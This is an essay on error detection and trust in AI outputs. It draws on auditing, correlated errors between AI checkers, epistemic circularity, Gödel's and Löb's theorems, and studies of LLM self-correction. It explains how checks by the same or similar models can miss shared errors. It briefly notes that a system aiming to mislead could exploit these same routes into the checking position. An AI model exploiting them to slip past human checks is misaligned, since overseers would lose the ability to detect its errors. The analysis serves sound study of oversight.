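# Whether a System Can Occupy the Position from Which Its Own Errors Would Be Detected, and What Follows for Trust in AI Outputs

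## What a check consists of and how a system can take its place

Error detection nearly always works by comparison. A proofreader compares the printed page with the manuscript, and an auditor compares a company's accounts with its invoices. They can find an error because the manuscript or the invoice does not contain it. If one clerk had typed the same wrong figure into both the invoice and the accounts, the two would match and the auditor would find nothing.

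People now use artificial intelligence (AI) models to summarise documents, write software and answer questions, and often to check that work as well. An old question therefore now matters in practice: can a source of errors come to occupy the place from which people would notice them? We call that place the checking position.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarize a 60-page contract. The summary gives the notice period as 30 days, but the notice period in the contract is 90 days. A user who plans around the summary will give notice two months late and may have to pay for both months. Before relying on the figure, the user could ask the assistant whether it is sure, ask a second assistant, read a quotation from the contract that the first assistant supplies, decide that 30 days sounds normal, or not check at all. The user could also open the contract and read the clause, which takes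 longer.

### The parts of a check

A check consists of an output, a standard, a comparison between the two, and someone who acts on a mismatch. In the example, the output is "30 days" and the standard is whatever the user compares it with, such as the clause itself, a second assistant's answer, or a memory of other contracts. Auditors break down a check in much the same way. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a guide to writing up audit results, defines the "criteria" as what performance ought to be and the "condition" as the situation that exists. The auditor works out the cause and effect of the gap between them, then recommends a correction.

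Two checks can seem identical but rest on different standards. In software testing, the part of a test that decides whether a program's output is correct is called the oracle. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, review tests in which a large language model writes the oracle or acts as one. They separate how an oracle computes pass or fail from what gives the verdict its authority, meaning what a person could point to if someone challenged it. "A second assistant approved the summary" describes only how the verdict was computed. The second assistant may have compared the summary with clause 14 of the contract, or it may have relied on what its training data suggest about contracts in general. Its reply could read the same either way, but only the comparison with clause 14 had a good chance of exposing the error.

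A comparison also needs someone in a position to make it. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005), a review of psychological work on how people notice their own errors, lists the conditions for spotting an unexpected result. The person must have some expectation, the effects must be perceptible, someone must be watching closely enough, and the person must be able to connect the surprise with the action that caused it. A user who has never thought about notice periods fails the first condition, because "30 days" can't surprise someone who expected no particular number.

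Someone then has to act on the result of the comparison. Blavier and colleagues distinguish detecting that an error has occurred, identifying it, and recovering from it. A person can manage one step without the next. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, separating whether the agent starts a check, what the check shows, and whether the finished work is correct. It also allows for a check that yields no usable result, for instance because it timed out. People easily mistake that outcome for a pass. If the second assistant cannot open the contract file and replies with general remarks about notice periods, the user gets an answer even though nothing was compared. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly recommends that a report of a check state what the checker examined and where,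 separately from any statement of confidence. A reference such as "Compared with clause 14, page 41" gives the user something to follow up, which "I am confident" does not.

### Independence, correlated errors and catch rate

An independent check does not tend to fail in the same cases as the output it checks, or for the same reasons. A check can be a separate object without being independent. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its contents are true, though any misprint would be in every copy.

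Correlated errors are errors that two sources make on the same items more often than would happen by chance. Nuclear engineers have long dealt with the mechanical version, common cause failures, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. For example, if a plant's two backup pumps share one power cable, a cut in that cable disables both.

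How much this matters is a matter of arithmetic. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two readers who judge the same claims, and use the term false agreement for the event that both accept a false one. If the readers' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

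The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would give. The rest is the extra overlap from correlation.

Carry this over to contracts. Assistant A gets the notice period wrong in 10 percent of them and assistant B in 5 percent, and whenever both are wrong they give the same wrong number. Out of 1,000 contracts, A errs on 100 and B on 50. With ρ at zero, both err on 5. If A also errs on every contract that defeats B, both err on 50, ten times as many, though neither assistant has become any less accurate. (The correlation is then about 0.69. It cannot reach 1 while the two error rates differ.)

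The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker identifies as wrong. Suppose A checks B's 50 wrong answers and the user looks into every disagreement. If the errors are independent, A disagrees with B on 45 of the 50, a catch rate of 90 percent. If the errors overlap completely, A agrees with all 50 and catches none. A is right on 90 percent of contracts in both cases, so a checker's general accuracy does not determine its catch rate. Han (2026) argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that an AI checker may be excellent on errors picked at random and still miss those that a particular model tends to make. The catch rate for a model therefore has to be measured on that model's own errors.

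These numbers assume that when A and B are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. If one gives 30 days and the other 60, the user sees a mismatch and learns that at least one of them is wrong. For this reason, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures correlation by how often two models agree when both are wrong. Overall agreement would be misleading, since two good models often agree because both are right.

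The other refinement concerns false alarms. To be useful, a checker has to treat wrong outputs differently from right ones. A checker that rejects everything catches every error, but it also rejects every correct output. *Noise-Aware Testing of NISQ Quantum Programs* (2026) notes that a software oracle that accepts every run raises no false alarms but detects nothing.

### Four routes into the checking position

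The user's five shortcuts reduce to four ways the assistant, or something that shares its errors, can take the place of the check.

In one kind of check, the system or a similar one does the judging, as when a user asks the assistant "are you sure?" or puts the question to a second assistant. Whether this works depends on the kind of error. Psychologists distinguish a slip, where a person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, from a mistake, where the plan itself is wrong. Blavier and colleagues explain that a person can notice a slip because it conflicts with their intention, while a mistake fits the intention perfectly. If the assistant found the 90-day notice clause but wrote "30", a second look may well reveal the discrepancy. If it mistook the 30-day payment clause for the notice clause, a second look based on the same reading will find no discrepancy. A second assistant helps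 to the extent that it would not misread the contract in the same way.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) requires government auditors to watch for a "self-review threat", the danger that they will not properly evaluate judgments or services for which they were themselves responsible. Its standards also treat all the offices of one audit organisation as a single organisation when assessing independence, so a firm cannot remove the threat by sending someone from another branch. Whether two AI models from one developer are more like two branches of a firm or two rival firms depends on how their errors overlap, not on whether they have different names.

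The system can also supply the standard against which the user checks its answer. Suppose the user correctly finds that the summary and the quotation beneath it both give 30 days. The quotation came from the same reading of the contract as the summary, so both may reflect the same mistake. The assistant may have copied the payment clause word for word and presented it as the notice clause, in which case the quotation is genuine and matches the summary, but the answer is wrong. One of GAO's examples of self-review is an audit organisation that prepared the original data behind the records it now audits. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which examines AI-written engineering simulations, uses the term "non-independent verification" for cases where a program and the calculations meant to test it share an unvalidated assumption or error. If the quotation comes with a page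 number, the user can turn to that page and check the answer against the contract itself.

Third, the system may shape the user's sense of what is plausible. A user who thinks that 30 days sounds about right is comparing the figure with general knowledge. That knowledge may be wholly independent of the assistant and still be too coarse to catch the error. It would be enough to rule out "30 years", but 30 and 90 days are both ordinary notice periods. It may also stop being independent over time, since someone who has read most contracts through an assistant's summaries has partly learned from the assistant what a normal contract looks like. Repetition alone may contribute through the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer because one has encountered it before.

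Finally, the system can leave the user seeing no reason to check. The user has the contract and could settle the matter in a minute by comparing the summary with clause 14. But the user does not make the comparison, perhaps because the summary looks finished or because the last fifty caused no trouble. If the summary is wrong, this is overreliance, which means accepting a system's wrong output when one could have found out that it was wrong.

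None of these routes requires deception or intent. The assistant that mistook the payment clause for the notice clause had nothing to conceal, but its quotation would still mislead the user. The auditing standards likewise list self-review separately from self-interest and bias, so an auditor with no stake in the result and no prejudice about it can still fail to be independent. A system that did aim to mislead could use all four routes, exploiting the same weaknesses that let ordinary errors through.

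### A strong claim and a weak one

The worry that a system has taken over the checking position can mean two different things. The strong claim is that no check is possible, because every standard anyone could use either comes from the system or shares its errors. The weak claim is that the check people actually use no longer distinguishes right from wrong, even if better checks exist.

The strong claim may hold in a case Wittgenstein imagines, where a diarist writes "S" in a calendar whenever a certain private sensation occurs. Only the diarist's own impression fixes what "S" means. On a common reading, the problem goes beyond poor memory, because no standard exists by which today's "S" could be right or wrong, so whatever seems right to the diarist counts as right. Critics reply that some checking is possible even in the private case. The contract is clearly different, because it contained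 the number 90 before the assistant wrote anything.

The weak claim can still be true of the contract, and the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo supplies a test for it. According to Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, data are evidence for a claim only if the claim agrees with them and has passed a severe test, one it would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. Suppose the assistant would answer "yes" to "are you sure?" whether the true figure was 30 or 90. Its "yes" then agrees with the summary but gives the user no evidence about the contract.

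Han quantifies the same idea for AI checkers as a ratio, the share of right answers a checker accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. When the checker accepts an answer, the ratio multiplies the odds that the answer is right. If the assistant reports notice periods correctly nine times in ten, those odds start at 9 to 1. A checker that accepts 95 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones has a ratio of about 3.2, so its approval raises the odds to 28.5 to 1, or from 90 percent to nearly 97. A checker that accepts 95 percent of both has a ratio of 1, so its approval leaves the odds at 9 to 1. Mayo's severity measures how well a test has probed a claim but does not give the claim's probability, which Han's ratio is used to calculate. Mayo and Han agree that a pass is worth nothing when wrong answers pass as easily as right ones.

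The weak claim therefore comes in degrees and can be tested. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes one method from software, in which each automatic check ships with deliberately broken examples it must reject. This reveals when a check has stopped detecting anything. A user could do something similar by altering the notice period in a correct summary and asking the second assistant to review it. That would show whether the assistant can catch a planted error, but not whether it catches the errors it tends to share with the first.

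Evidence for the weak claim is not evidence for the strong one. If a second assistant repeats the first one's misreading of a contract every time, people can still find the error by reading the contract. If no standard were free of the error, they would have no such remedy and could only decide how far to rely on a source they cannot test. Which claim holds must therefore be settled separately for each route. The strong claim is most plausible where the question is whether a source is reliable as a whole and the only evidence comes from that source. Philosophers call relying on a source to conclude that the same source is reliable epistemic circularity. The strong claim is least plausible where people have simply stopped looking. The standard may be perfect there, but the user accepts every answer, right or wrong, so the ratio is exactly 1.

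## Why a source's own word cannot establish its reliability

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who has no idea whether her fuel gauge works. She cannot see into the tank and does not remember when she last filled it. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full, concludes that the reading is correct, and counts one success for the gauge. The next day it reads "¼", and she counts another success in the same way. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) discusses a version in which she does this for ten days and then concludes from the perfect record that the gauge is reliable. The gauge happens to be reliable, but Roxanne has learned nothing about its reliability, because her record would be just as good if the needle moved at random.

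Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's bootstraps. Barnett compares it with a more direct procedure, which he calls self-verification. For example, a visitor named Raymond arrives on an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" The stranger says yes, and Raymond believes it.

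Both procedures are epistemically circular, but Raymond's question at least had two possible answers. We can calculate whether that makes his procedure any better than Roxanne's.

### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose Raymond begins by thinking that the stranger is equally likely to be a knight, a knave or a fool. A knight will say "yes", truthfully. A knave will also say "yes", because the correct answer is "no". A fool will say "yes" half the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, tells Raymond to multiply each starting probability by the chance of a "yes" from that kind of islander, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

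P(knight, given "yes") = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 0.4.

The probability that the stranger is a knave is also 0.4, and the probability that he is a fool drops to 0.2. Raymond has learned that a fool is less likely, but he still can't tell a knight from a knave by the answer, and he is no better off if he wants directions to the harbour. Before he asked, the chance that the stranger would answer his next question correctly was one half. It is still one half afterwards, with 0.4 coming from the knight and 0.1 from the fool.

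If there are no knaves on the island, an islander's "yes" becomes evidence that he is a knight. In Barnett's example, Carol knows that a stranger is equally likely to be a knight or a fool. If he says that he is a knight, the probability that he is one rises to two thirds. His word would be stronger evidence about someone else. If he said that a second islander was a knight, and Carol had started with even chances about that islander too, the probability that the second islander was a knight would rise to three quarters. The difference arises because a fool can wrongly call another islander either a knight or a fool, but the only false thing he can say about himself is that he is a knight.

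Raymond would do better to ask a question whose answer he already knows. If the stranger says that two and two make four, he is not a knave, and the odds that he is a knight rather than a fool are 2 to 1. After five such questions, all answered correctly, they are 32 to 1. Even "Are you a fool?" would help. A knave is not a fool, so he has to answer "yes", which means that a "no" rules him out. But this works only because Raymond knows that knaves get every question wrong. An ordinary liar, who can choose which lies to tell, would also say "no". Both kinds of question help only because of something Raymond did not learn from the stranger.

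The ratio that Han uses for AI checkers covers all these cases. Let a "pass" be any favourable result of a source's check on itself. Then

odds of reliability after a pass = odds before × P(pass, if reliable) / P(pass, if unreliable).

Suppose a source is as likely to be reliable as not, and that reliable sources pass a test 95 percent of the time. How strongly a pass supports the source's reliability then depends only on how often unreliable sources also pass.

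| Unreliable sources that pass | Ratio | Probability of reliability after a pass | Probability of reliability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 1.58 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

In every row, the average of the last two columns, weighted by how often each result occurs, equals our starting confidence. In the middle row, a pass occurs 77.5 percent of the time and a fail 22.5 percent, so the weighted average of 0.61 and 0.11 is 0.50. A self-check is therefore evidence only to the extent that it could have lowered our confidence. If no result could lower it, no result could raise it either, because the average would then exceed the starting value.

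Roxanne's procedure belongs in the top row. She compares each reading with a belief that she took from the reading, so the two match whether or not the gauge is reliable. The ratio is 1 each day, and the combined ratio after ten days is still 1. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, mentions the obvious remedy of measuring the fuel with a dipstick. Barnett supposes that the gauge has five possible readings and that an unreliable gauge gives them at random. Such a gauge would match the dipstick about one day in five, and would match it ten days in a row about once in ten million tries. If a reliable gauge always matches, ten matches with the dipstick multiply the odds of reliability by roughly ten million, even if the gauge readings are the same ten that Roxanne took.

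Real drivers are rarely in Roxanne's position. Bondy observes in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* that they see the needle fall as they drive and rise when they fill up, which is already an independent check on the gauge. To imagine Roxanne without one, he suggests picturing a family car that she never drives but switches on every day to look at the gauge.

### The dispute over what goes wrong

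Most philosophers agree that Roxanne and Raymond have gone wrong, but they disagree about where. Barnett thinks they went wrong at the first step. Roxanne had no reason to think the gauge was reliable, so she should not have believed on day one that the tank was full. Raymond should not trust what the stranger says about himself for the same reason that he should not trust what the stranger says about the weather. Barnett calls this view reductionism because it reduces the fault in circular reasoning to the more ordinary fault of trusting an unverified source on any subject.

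He also puts a number on the trust that a source deserves. A listener's confidence in what a source reports should equal the source's expected reliability, meaning the average of its possible reliabilities weighted by how probable each one is. If a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing between two answers, its expected reliability is (½ × 100%) + (½ × 50%) = 75 percent. The rule assumes that the listener has no prior leaning on the question and that the source is not biased towards one answer. (Raymond's question breaks the second assumption, since both knights and knaves always say "yes" to it.)

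Trusting a source slightly too much can make it seem more reliable than the evidence warrants. Barnett adapts an example from Jonathan Weisberg in which Charles knows that his barometer is equally likely to be 95 percent reliable or perfect, so each reading deserves 97.5 percent confidence. Charles instead treats each reading as certain. After a hundred days he is certain that all hundred readings were correct, which would happen with a 95 percent reliable barometer only about six times in a thousand. He concludes that his barometer is almost certainly perfect, though he has never compared it with anything.

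Antireductionists accept Roxanne's first step and object only to what she infers from it. People routinely believe fuel gauges they haven't tested, and it seems harsh to say that none of them has good reason to think there is petrol in the tank. Barnett replies that the first step is hard to accept without the rest. If Roxanne may believe that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", then she may surely believe that the gauge is right today. If she may believe that on each of ten days, she may believe that the gauge has made no errors in that time. And a gauge with five possible readings that has been right ten times in a row is almost certainly reliable. An antireductionist has to reject one of these inferences, and rejecting any of them leaves Roxanne believing some things while refusing to believe what plainly follows from them, or what they make overwhelmingly probable.

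Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the difficulty extends well beyond gauges. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* attributes to him the principle KR, that a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows the source is reliable. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* lists Alvin Goldman, Robert Nozick and Ernest Sosa among the many philosophers who reject KR. Cohen argued that rejecting it makes some knowledge far too easy to get. Suppose a table looks red, and I conclude that it is red. If it is red, it is not a white table under a red lamp, so it seems that I can rule out that possibility without having looked at the lighting.

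Melchior's *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* argues that only three positions remain, none of them comfortable. We can accept easy knowledge, give up closure (the principle that people who know something also know whatever they recognize follows from it), or insist that every source be vetted before use, in which case vetting can never begin. Before trusting one thermometer, we would need a second to test it, a third to test the second, and so on.

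Cohen himself looked for a way to check the reliability of perception without using it. In a later paper, *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* (2015), Van Cleve describes and rejects the attempt. Without looking at any card, I suppose that a certain card looks red to me. People who reject KR accept the rule that a thing's looking red is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that it is red. Using that rule, I infer within the supposition that the card is red. I then drop the supposition and conclude that if the card looks red, it is red. After repeating this for many cards, I conclude that my colour vision is reliable, without having looked at any of them. Van Cleve objects that what justifies me in believing that a card is red is the experience of its looking red, and supposing that I have an experience does not give me one.

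Van Cleve had concluded in a 2003 article that we must either accept some circular reasoning or know nothing through our senses, and he preferred the circularity. Barnett finds that option unattractive but does not rule it out. Van Cleve's argument is that the alternative is worse, which is no reason to think that Roxanne's ten-day record would have exposed a bad gauge.

Anyone who defends some forms of circular reasoning must therefore explain why Roxanne's looks so poor. One proposal is that it fails only as a way to persuade doubters, because anyone who doubts the gauge will also doubt its readings. Michael Bergmann similarly held that circular reasoning is harmless where nobody has, or should have, serious doubts about the source, and useless where somebody does. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody in Vogel's story doubts the gauge. Roxanne doesn't know whether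 it works, and she should not be able to find out just by reading it for ten days.

Vogel's original target was reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge, deduction and induction are all reliable, so each of her steps appears to be justified under reliabilism. Briesen defends the theory by treating bootstrapping as a process in its own right. People can apply it to good and bad instruments alike and will conclude that both are reliable, so the process is unreliable even when each step looks sound. Bondy argues similarly and considers Hilary Kornblith's case of a person with an unconscious knack for bootstrapping only from good instruments. Bondy grants that this person's conclusions would be justified, but he credits the knack and maintains that bootstrapping would still be a bad method.

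### Investigations that cannot be lost

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum points out that Roxanne could have known before she began that no reading would count against the gauge. Titelbaum calls an inquiry like this a no-lose investigation and gives three conditions for one. At the start, the investigator lacks justification for some claim. She knows that at a particular later time she will not have justification for its denial. She also knows that if the claim is true, she will by then have justification for believing it. Titelbaum argues that, apart from special cases such as those involving memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows all three conditions to hold together.

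His example is a King of England who has heard an unreliable rumour that the visiting jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The King orders Giacomo to describe his conquests to the court. If the rumour is true, the stories must be true, and if it is false, Giacomo must invent convincing ones. Disobedience is punishable by death, so the King can count on hearing convincing stories either way. Even if Giacomo really is a ladies' man and everything he tells the court is true, the King has no more reason to believe the rumour than he had before hearing the stories.

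For someone who reasons by Bayes' theorem, the table above is argument enough, since the stories have a ratio of 1. Titelbaum needs a longer argument because on some theories of justification, including reliabilism, true stories from a reliable jester could justify the King's belief even though he cannot tell them from false ones. Titelbaum proves that no-lose investigations are impossible if people are always in a position to recognise when they lack justification. He tentatively suggests that calling a check "independent" may partly mean that the person checking would be able to tell if the result were negative. He finds earlier versions of this idea in Karl Popper's view that a theory can be tested only if it could be shown false, and in Nozick's condition that a person who knows something would not have believed it had it been false.

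Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it, because I can find out that I am conscious by a process that could never show otherwise, and nobody thinks this makes my belief less justified. Titelbaum replies that this process is not a no-lose investigation, because whenever I am awake to conduct the inquiry, I already have justification for the belief. Roxanne, by contrast, starts out not knowing whether her gauge is reliable and hopes to learn this from its readings.

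### Seeming right and being right

In section 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a related problem for a diarist who writes "S" for a private sensation. The diarist cannot define "S" in other words, so he tries to fix its meaning by concentrating on the sensation and impressing the connection on himself. Impressing it on himself can only mean ensuring that he remembers the connection correctly in future, but he has no criterion of correctness. Wittgenstein writes that one would like to say "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which only means that we cannot speak of "right" here.

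Readers disagree about what is missing. On one reading, the diarist has only an uncheckable memory to decide whether today's sensation is the same as last week's. A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that this argument would rule out ordinary checks too, because every check ends in something that a person recognises without a further check. A traveller who looks up a train in a printed timetable, for example, still has to recognise the numerals on the page. On Ayer's view, if unchecked recognition is good enough for the timetable, it should be good enough for the diary.

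Anthony Kenny and others replied that the objection misses the point because the diarist never succeeded in giving "S" a meaning, so there is nothing for his memory to get right or wrong. On the memory reading, the diarist resembles Roxanne, who is asking about a real tank that she cannot see into. On Kenny's reading, the diarist has nothing comparable to the tank to ask about. Claims about fuel levels, train times and the wording of documents have a settled meaning whether or not anyone can check them, so Ayer's version of the problem applies to them but Kenny's does not.

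In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers someone who is unsure of a departure time and tries to check it by recalling how the timetable page looked. He argues that the remembered page can confirm the time only if that memory can itself be tested for correctness. Otherwise, he says, it is like buying more copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

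A real timetable avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the traveller's memory. But reading it requires eyesight, which must also be shown to be reliable.

### Are people in the same position?

William Alston, who introduced the term "epistemic circularity" in its present sense, argued that nobody can vindicate perception, memory or reasoning without using them. By a reliable source he meant only one that gives mostly true beliefs in the situations people normally meet, so he was not asking for proof that it would work in a world run by a deceiving demon. The natural way to support even this modest claim about perception is to use its track record, which means collecting many perceptual beliefs, finding out how many were true, and generalising. But people have to use perception again to find out whether those beliefs were true. Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick,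 but she would have to read its marks and remember what she read yesterday. If a source's own word cannot establish its reliability, people seem to be in the same position with their own faculties as Roxanne is with her gauge.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston held that if perception is in fact reliable, and justification requires nothing more, then the premises of the track-record argument are justified and can support its conclusion, even though the argument is circular. He recognised that the same is true of crystal-ball gazing. If it is reliable, its record can show that it is. People who ask about reliability want help with "discriminating those that can be reasonably trusted from those that cannot", and a circular argument gives them none. For a time Alston fell back on a practical defence, that it is reasonable for people to keep their existing ways of forming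 beliefs because they have no alternative. He later dropped this argument, which a sceptic could have accepted anyway, since being practical does not make a belief true.

A natural reply is that people have more than one source. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. A diary can contradict a memory, and a friend can contradict both. These sources are partly independent, so they could disagree far more than they do, and their agreement should be some evidence that they are reliable.

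A source's own word is still some evidence of its reliability. Goldman pointed out that if vision were unreliable in a random way, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs and people would notice, so coherence is evidence against random unreliability. Keith DeRose made a related point in defence of Descartes, whose critics accused him of using reason to prove that reason can be trusted. Thomas Reid had compared this to settling doubts about a man's honesty by asking the man. DeRose replied that a faculty can turn out to undermine itself, so it is worth knowing when one does not.

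Coherence is much weaker evidence that a source is not a knave, meaning one designed to mislead. Barnett argues that Descartes also had to worry that a demon had designed his reason to mislead him, and we would expect a faculty designed that way to produce the belief that it is reliable. People also judge coherence by remembering earlier beliefs and reasoning about them, so using coherence to test perception relies on memory and reasoning, two other faculties that Alston had put in question.

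Melchior's thermometer example shows the limits of checking one source against another. If I compare two thermometers and they agree, this is good evidence that both are accurate, provided that any faults in them would be unrelated, because two thermometers that were wrong for separate reasons would rarely show the same wrong temperature. But if both came from a batch with the scale printed five degrees too high, they would agree every time, so their agreement alone cannot rule out a shared error. A third thermometer from the same batch would not help me detect it. A pan of boiling water would be a better test, since its temperature does not depend on how anyone printed the scale.

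Correlated errors therefore limit the reply, especially when the question is whether all of a person's sources are reliable. People can test each source against some of the others, but they have no further source with which to test all of them at once. Melchior points out a strange consequence: if people may not use a source to certify itself, someone could know that each of their sources is reliable and still not know that their sources are reliable overall.

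So Alston is right about the whole collection, but it does not follow that Roxanne's gauge is in the same position. People must rely on some source to test any source, but it need not be the one they are testing. They may have no alternative when testing perception as a whole, but they can test gauges, thermometers, newspapers and witnesses against other sources. Having to trust their eyes without proof gives them no reason to trust an untested gauge when they could check it with a dipstick.

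Barnett thinks that people may rely on their own faculties without first showing them to be reliable, but that external sources such as gauges and other people need prior support. Sosa draws a similar line between the senses and instruments. Melchior objects that it is hard to find a principle that justifies treating them differently, apart from the wish to avoid scepticism. Whether or not there is such a principle, the two differ in practice, because a driver can check a gauge against something else, while nobody can check all their faculties at once this way.

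### Gödel, Löb and theories that vouch for themselves

Mathematicians faced an exact version of this problem. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of mathematics using only elementary methods that nobody doubted. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published theorems that ended this hope in its original form.

Let T be a formal theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program could list. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is more than enough. Sentences about numbers can encode sentences about proofs, so T can express claims about what T proves. □A is the standard arithmetical sentence meaning "T proves A", and Con(T), meaning "T is consistent", is shorthand for "not □(0 = 1)".

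**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** If T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

**Löb's theorem.** For every sentence A, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

Martin Löb published the second result in 1955. The sentence □A → A means "if T proves A, then A is true", so it expresses T's soundness about A. By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only if it also proves A itself.

The proof turns on a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's methods yield a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → A. In effect, L means "if T proves this very sentence, then A". Now suppose that T proves □A → A, and reason within T:

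1. Assume □L, that T proves L. Then T also proves □L → A, which is equivalent to L.
2. If T proves L, then T proves that it proves L. So T proves □L as well.
3. Putting these together, T proves A. That is □A, and since we have □A → A, we get A.
4. Dropping the assumption leaves □L → A. But this is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L, and from □L and □L → A it proves A.

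Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let A be the false sentence 0 = 1. Then □A → A is equivalent to Con(T). If T proved Con(T), it would prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem, making T inconsistent.

An inconsistent theory, by contrast, can prove its own consistency. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a theory that proves one also proves every sentence in its language, including Con(T). Knights and knaves both say they are truthful, but among theories that meet the conditions above, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency. A proof of Con(T) in such a theory T would therefore show that T is inconsistent.

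Even if Gödel had been wrong and every consistent theory proved its own consistency, such a proof would give no reassurance. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that of its own consistency, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Dan Willard has constructed weak systems of arithmetic that do prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem does not apply to them because they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. But someone who doubted one of these systems could not settle the doubt by reading its proof, since an inconsistent system would contain one too.

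Mathematicians can prove a theory consistent from outside the theory. Gerhard Gentzen did this for Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a principle of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Its consistency also follows from the usual axioms of set theory. But anyone who doubts arithmetic can then question Gentzen's principle or set theory, just as someone who checks one thermometer against another can ask who tested the second.

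Neither theorem implies that a system cannot find its own mistakes. A particular mistake is finite, whereas Con(T) is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs, that none of them ends in 0 = 1. If line 12 of a proof does not follow from the lines above it, a simple program can discover this by applying the rules, and T itself can prove that the supposed proof is invalid. Even an inconsistency in T could be discovered, because some finite proof would end in 0 = 1, and a program that worked through all of T's proofs in order would eventually reach it. But if T is consistent, it cannot prove that no such proof exists.

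Consistency is also a much lower standard than truth. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then adding the false axiom that it is inconsistent produces a theory that is still consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This new theory proves its own inconsistency, which is false. So a theory's proof about its own consistency can be wrong whether it concludes that the theory is consistent or inconsistent.

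Both theorems concern what follows from a fixed set of axioms. They have no bearing on whether a bookkeeper who adds up a column again will notice a digit they miscopied the first time. That depends on how often the second attempt repeats the first one's error, which has to be measured.

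## How well AI models find their own errors

A language model that reviews its own answer is much like a bookkeeper checking their own accounts, since it usually works from the same material it used to write the answer.

### What a review consists of

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from the preceding text and its weights, the numbers set in training. To have the model review its answer, a user or program gives it the original question, that answer and an instruction to look for mistakes. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the standard name, intrinsic self-correction, for reviews in which the model receives no search results, program output or hint about whether the answer was right.

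Suppose the assistant in the contract example has mistaken the payment clause for the notice clause. During the review it reads the same contract with the same weights, so whatever caused the mistake is still present. The text now also includes its earlier answer, which may make it more likely to repeat the mistake. The philosopher Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which a model became more confident in its earlier answer when that answer was visible to it.

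The second pass can still turn out differently. The model may write out more of its working, or it may happen to produce different tokens, since many systems choose each token partly at random. Checking may also be easier than answering. In a satisfiability problem (SAT), each variable in a logical formula must be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Finding suitable values can take a long search, but testing a proposed solution only requires going through the formula one clause at a time. Checking the notice period isn't easier in this way, because to check "30 days" the model has to find the right clause and understand it, which is the step that went wrong.

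A review can also bring in new information, for example by running code or opening a source. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool to test whether the web links they had cited worked. After these checks, 0.6 percent of GPT-5.1's links were dead. The smaller GPT-5-nano had the same independent check but often failed to act on its results. It kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes through as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5 percent of its final links were dead.

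### The finding of 2023

Early papers reported that models improved their reasoning by reviewing it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the improvement disappeared when the models had no outside help. They asked each model to answer a question, critique its answer, and then answer again using the critique. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems had fallen from 95.5 to 89.0 percent. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9 to 74.7 percent on the same problems, and from 75.8 to 41.8 percent on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

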